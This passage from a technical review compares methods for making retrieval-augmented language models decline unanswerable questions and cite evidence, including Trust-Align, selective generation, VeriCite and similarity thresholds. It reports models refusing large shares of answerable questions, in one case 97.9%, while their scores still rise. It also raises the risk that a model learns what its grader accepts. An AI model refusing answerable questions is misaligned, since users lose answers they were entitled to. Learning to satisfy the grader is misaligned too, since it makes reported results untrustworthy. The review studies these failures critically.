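Trust-Score separates the system that checks first from the other two, which citation F1 did not do. But the other two score within half a point of each other, although they fail in opposite ways and no hospital or search company would treat them as interchangeable. The equal weights are a choice and do not reflect how much harm each error does.

The citation part of Trust-Score can also rest on very few answers. Song and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the 948 questions of ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and told it to decline if the documents lacked an answer. The documents supported an answer to 610 of the questions, but the model answered only 14. It scored 86.5 for citations and had a Trust-Score of 39.4. Llama 2 7B answered no questions, so its citation score was zero and its Trust-Score was 8.8. The citations in those 14 answers account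 for nearly all of the 30-point gap between the two models.

### Trust-Align

Song and colleagues also built a training method, Trust-Align, to raise the score. It applies DPO to pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which they made in four steps:

1. They took about 10,000 questions from the training portions of three question sets.
2. They combined each question with different sets of documents. Some contained expected facts, and others only resembled documents that did. This produced about 70,000 combinations.
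3. They wrote a preferred reply for each. If the documents supported an answer, GPT-4 joined the available facts into one, and software cited the smallest group of documents that covered them. Otherwise the preferred reply was a refusal.
4. For the rejected replies, they ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same material and collected its mistakes, which included missed refusals, false refusals, wrong or missing facts, superfluous citations and unsupported ones. They kept roughly the worst half, leaving 19,000 pairs.

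Because the rejected replies include refusals as well as answers, a model can't do well in this training by always declining. These are the results on ASQA:

| Model | Missed refusals | False refusals | Grounded citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 79.6% | 4.8% | 61.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, told to decline if necessary | 0.3% | 97.9% | 86.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to imitate the preferred replies | 48.8% | 19.8% | 81.0 | 66.5 |
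| Llama 3 8B, Trust-Align | 35.2% | 31.8% | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4, told to decline if necessary | 71.0% | 4.4% | 84.4 | 69.7 |

If a model declined questions at random, its two error rates would add up to about 100. Llama's add up to 84 with the ordinary prompt and 98 with the instruction to decline. The instruction moved the model from declining far too rarely to declining far too often, without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Trust-Align lowered the sum to 67, so it did make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

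Training on the preferred replies alone produced most of that improvement, reaching 69. Adding the rejected replies made this model more cautious and improved its citations, but made Llama 3.2 3B less cautious.

GPT-4's overall score is half a point higher than the trained Llama's, but its mix of errors is very different. It made almost no false refusals but answered 71% of the questions it should have declined.

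Refusals and citations also affect each other. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, Llama 3 8B answered every question, and its citation score fell from 88.3 to 81.4. Some of that fall is probably the effect shown in the three-system example, because the model now had to find citations for 338 questions whose documents contained no answer.

Across nine models and three question sets, Trust-Align beat the competing methods on Trust-Score in 26 of 27 combinations, but the trained models often refused many answerable questions. On QAMPARI, whose questions require lists as answers and mostly can't be answered from the supplied documents, the trained Llama 3 8B refused 50.2% of the answerable questions. Its Trust-Score was still 55.0, compared with 40.4 for GPT-4, which refused about 1% of the answerable questions.

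Training could make the model refuse an even larger share of answerable questions on unfamiliar material. ExpertQA contains 2,169 specialist questions that were not used in the training. The documents supported an answer to 682 of them, but the trained Llama 3.2 3B answered only about 157 questions, so it must have refused at least 77% of those it could have answered. Its Trust-Score still rose to 49.0, from 41.0 for the same model with a prompt alone, so a developer who looked only at that score could deploy a system that rarely answers.

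The citation gains may be somewhat overstated too. Song and colleagues used the NLI model TRUE both to prepare the training data and to grade the results, so a model could have learned what TRUE accepts in addition to what the documents support.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

Joren and colleagues left the model as it was and put a separate decision after it. To keep correct answers from memory, their method, selective generation, combines two signals:

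- **Sufficiency.** FLAMe, a grading model with 24 billion parameters, labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time and accepts the whole context if any one chunk is sufficient, so it could miss an answer that needs facts from two chunks.
- **Confidence.** The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. For commercial models, where repeated sampling is expensive, the prompt simply asks for the two likeliest answers and their probabilities.

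A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to examples with known outcomes, turns the two signals into a risk that the answer is wrong. With invented weights, it might look like this:

z = 2 − 3 × confidence − sufficiency

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the system declines whenever the risk is higher:

| Confidence | Passages | Risk | Decision |
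|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Sufficient | 0.31 | Answer |
| 0.60 | Insufficient | 0.55 | Decline |
| 0.95 | Insufficient | 0.30 | Answer |

Lowering the threshold makes the system decline more. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines the 30 riskiest questions, and 22 of its answers to them would have been wrong, it gets 52 of the remaining 70 right. Coverage falls to 70% and selective accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, but the model also withholds eight correct answers.

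Joren and colleagues report that their method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models chose to answer. The comparison is with a threshold on confidence alone, so the gain measures only what the sufficiency label adds to the ability to decline. For Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% at the strictest settings, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro it was over 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on the harder Musique questions, where the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. It got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its confidence alone was probably enough to predict most of the errors.

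Coverage falls by the same amount whether the system declines a question it should have answered or one it had no evidence for, so it doesn't measure false refusals. Joren and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of refusal. Their method does let a developer choose a strict threshold for medicine and a loose one for trivia without retraining.

### Training on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline to answer, with much less success than Song and colleagues had. They fine-tuned it on three versions of a set of 2,000 questions with passages. One version kept the original answers. The other two each replaced 400 answers with "I don't know", one at random and the other only where the passages were insufficient.

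| Training | Musique: correct | Musique: declined | Musique: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: declined | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 random refusals | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 refusals for insufficient passages | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

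Every trained version declined questions less often than the untrained model did. Even after the best-targeted training, the model invented an answer to about three-quarters of the Musique questions and declined one in 45.

This doesn't show that models can't learn to decline. Joren and colleagues counted sufficient passages in only 44% of the HotpotQA data they drew on, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples had insufficient passages. Of these, 400 taught the model to decline and about 720 still taught it to answer. The researchers also saved the model at two points in training and kept whichever version gave more correct answers, which favours a model that seldom declines.

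Song and colleagues' data were more consistent, because every question without supporting documents had a refusal as its preferred reply. They also used far more examples and trained all the model's weights, while Joren and colleagues trained only a small add-on. Any of these could explain the difference. Training on preferred and rejected pairs probably doesn't explain it, since imitation alone taught Llama 3 8B to decline about half of ASQA's unanswerable questions.

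### Checking claims before the user sees them

Another approach is to remove unsupported claims from a draft. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, do this without retraining the model. (The similarly named *VERICITE*, by Ma, Chu and Fuhr, is a separate study.) Their method has three stages:

1. The model drafts an answer from all the passages, with citations. TRUE compares each statement with the passages it cites, and software discards those that fail.
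2. The model reads each passage alone and judges whether it helps. If so, it answers from that passage only. TRUE checks these statements too, and the ones that pass receive a citation to the passage.
3. The model merges the surviving statements into a final answer, removing repetition and combining citations.

On ASQA, citation F1 for Llama 3 8B was 77.7 with the method and 69.5 with ordinary prompting. Removing TRUE's checks lowered citation F1 to 68.9 but barely changed the share of expected answers in the text (41.63% with the checks and 41.59% without). On a sample of 200 questions, citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama did its own checking and 80.1 when TRUE did the checking, so a separate checker seems worth having. However, ALCE's citation score normally relies on TRUE too, so some of the gain may come from using the same model as filter and grader.

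The method had a larger drawback on ELI5, whose questions ask for explanations. Citation F1 for Llama 3 8B rose from 38.3 to 59.1, but the share of expected claims that its answers included fell from 12.8% to 10.6%. That loss resembles a false refusal on a smaller scale, because the user doesn't get some of the useful content.

Qian and colleagues didn't measure refusals. A developer could add a rule to decline when no statement passes the check, but TRUE often fails to recognise sufficient passages, so the rule could produce many false refusals. It would also miss some necessary refusals, since a statement can pass the check without answering the question.

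In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) define a task called Answering with Faithfulness, in which a system must produce an answer and predict whether the passages support it. They adapt precision and recall to score the answer and the prediction jointly. Many applications already use such predictions to decide when to use a fallback, and Filice and colleagues show that improving the joint scores improves these applications.

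The effect of a mistaken prediction depends on what the system does next. If it declines whenever it predicts an unsupported answer, each supported answer it wrongly flags becomes a false refusal, whereas if it searches again, the user may only have to wait.

Both methods apply the passages-only standard. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that this standard counts correct but unsupported statements as errors. Their method, FRANQ, estimates separately how likely a statement is to be true if the passages support it and if they don't, then weights the two estimates by the chance of support. Suppose a statement has a 30% chance of being supported, a 95% chance of being true if it is supported, and an 80% chance of being true if it isn't. Its overall chance of being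 true is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845. A filter based on support would probably delete the statement, though a general assistant might reasonably keep it.

FRANQ detected factual errors more accurately than the existing methods that Fadeeva and colleagues compared it with. It could prevent some false refusals under the combined standard, but its estimates can't replace a citation.

### Thresholds on retrieval similarity

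The test that takes the least computation uses a score the retriever has already calculated. Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, describes a system that answers questions about American tax documents and declines when the best-matching passage scores below a set similarity. For most answerable questions, the best passage scored above 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match.

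Such a threshold can catch questions unrelated to the collection. But similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it contains the answer. The 2018 medal table, for example, would probably score well for the question about 2022. A high threshold could also make the system reject a question because the user worded it differently from the document. Shanivendra calls the signal "coarse but effective", though "coarse" is easier to defend than "effective".

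The evidence for the second is a test with 55 handwritten questions. The cited text fully supported the claims 94.5% of the time, and "abstention accuracy" was 88%, but the paper defines abstention accuracy in two ways. In the results, it is how often the system declined when the information was missing, which would mean that the system failed to decline in 12% of those cases. In the instructions to reviewers, it is how often a refusal was appropriate, which would mean that 12% of refusals were false. Neither definition measures the share of answerable questions that the system refused.

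The system also rejects any draft whose paragraphs lack properly formatted citations, and it declines to answer if repeated attempts fail. This check covers only the format, so a well-formatted citation to the wrong page would pass.

### When the user insists

Song, Joren, Qian and their colleagues tested their methods on standard benchmark questions, and Shanivendra used 55 ordinary requests for tax guidance. None of these tests included a user who argued with a refusal. Joren and colleagues also left out FreshQA's false-premise questions, which were the most similar to leading questions in their data. Answering with Faithfulness also covers factual questions and their passages, not arguments with users.

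User pressure would probably affect these methods differently. Trust-Align trains the model itself to decline, but it uses single questions, so the model isn't trained to handle a user who won't accept a refusal. A sufficiency check that receives only the original question and the passages would return the same verdict however often the user objected. The confidence estimate in selective generation is more vulnerable because it comes from the answering model, so an insistent user could change it if the conversation is part of the prompt. A similarity threshold is safe only if the system keeps comparing passages with the original question. If it searches again with the user's latest message, a claim that Germany won could retrieve pages about Germany that score well but don't support any answer.

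One drawback of keeping the check outside the conversation is that it will repeat a mistake even after a user correctly objects. The system would need to recheck the passages when a user points to specific evidence, but not when the user is merely unhappy.
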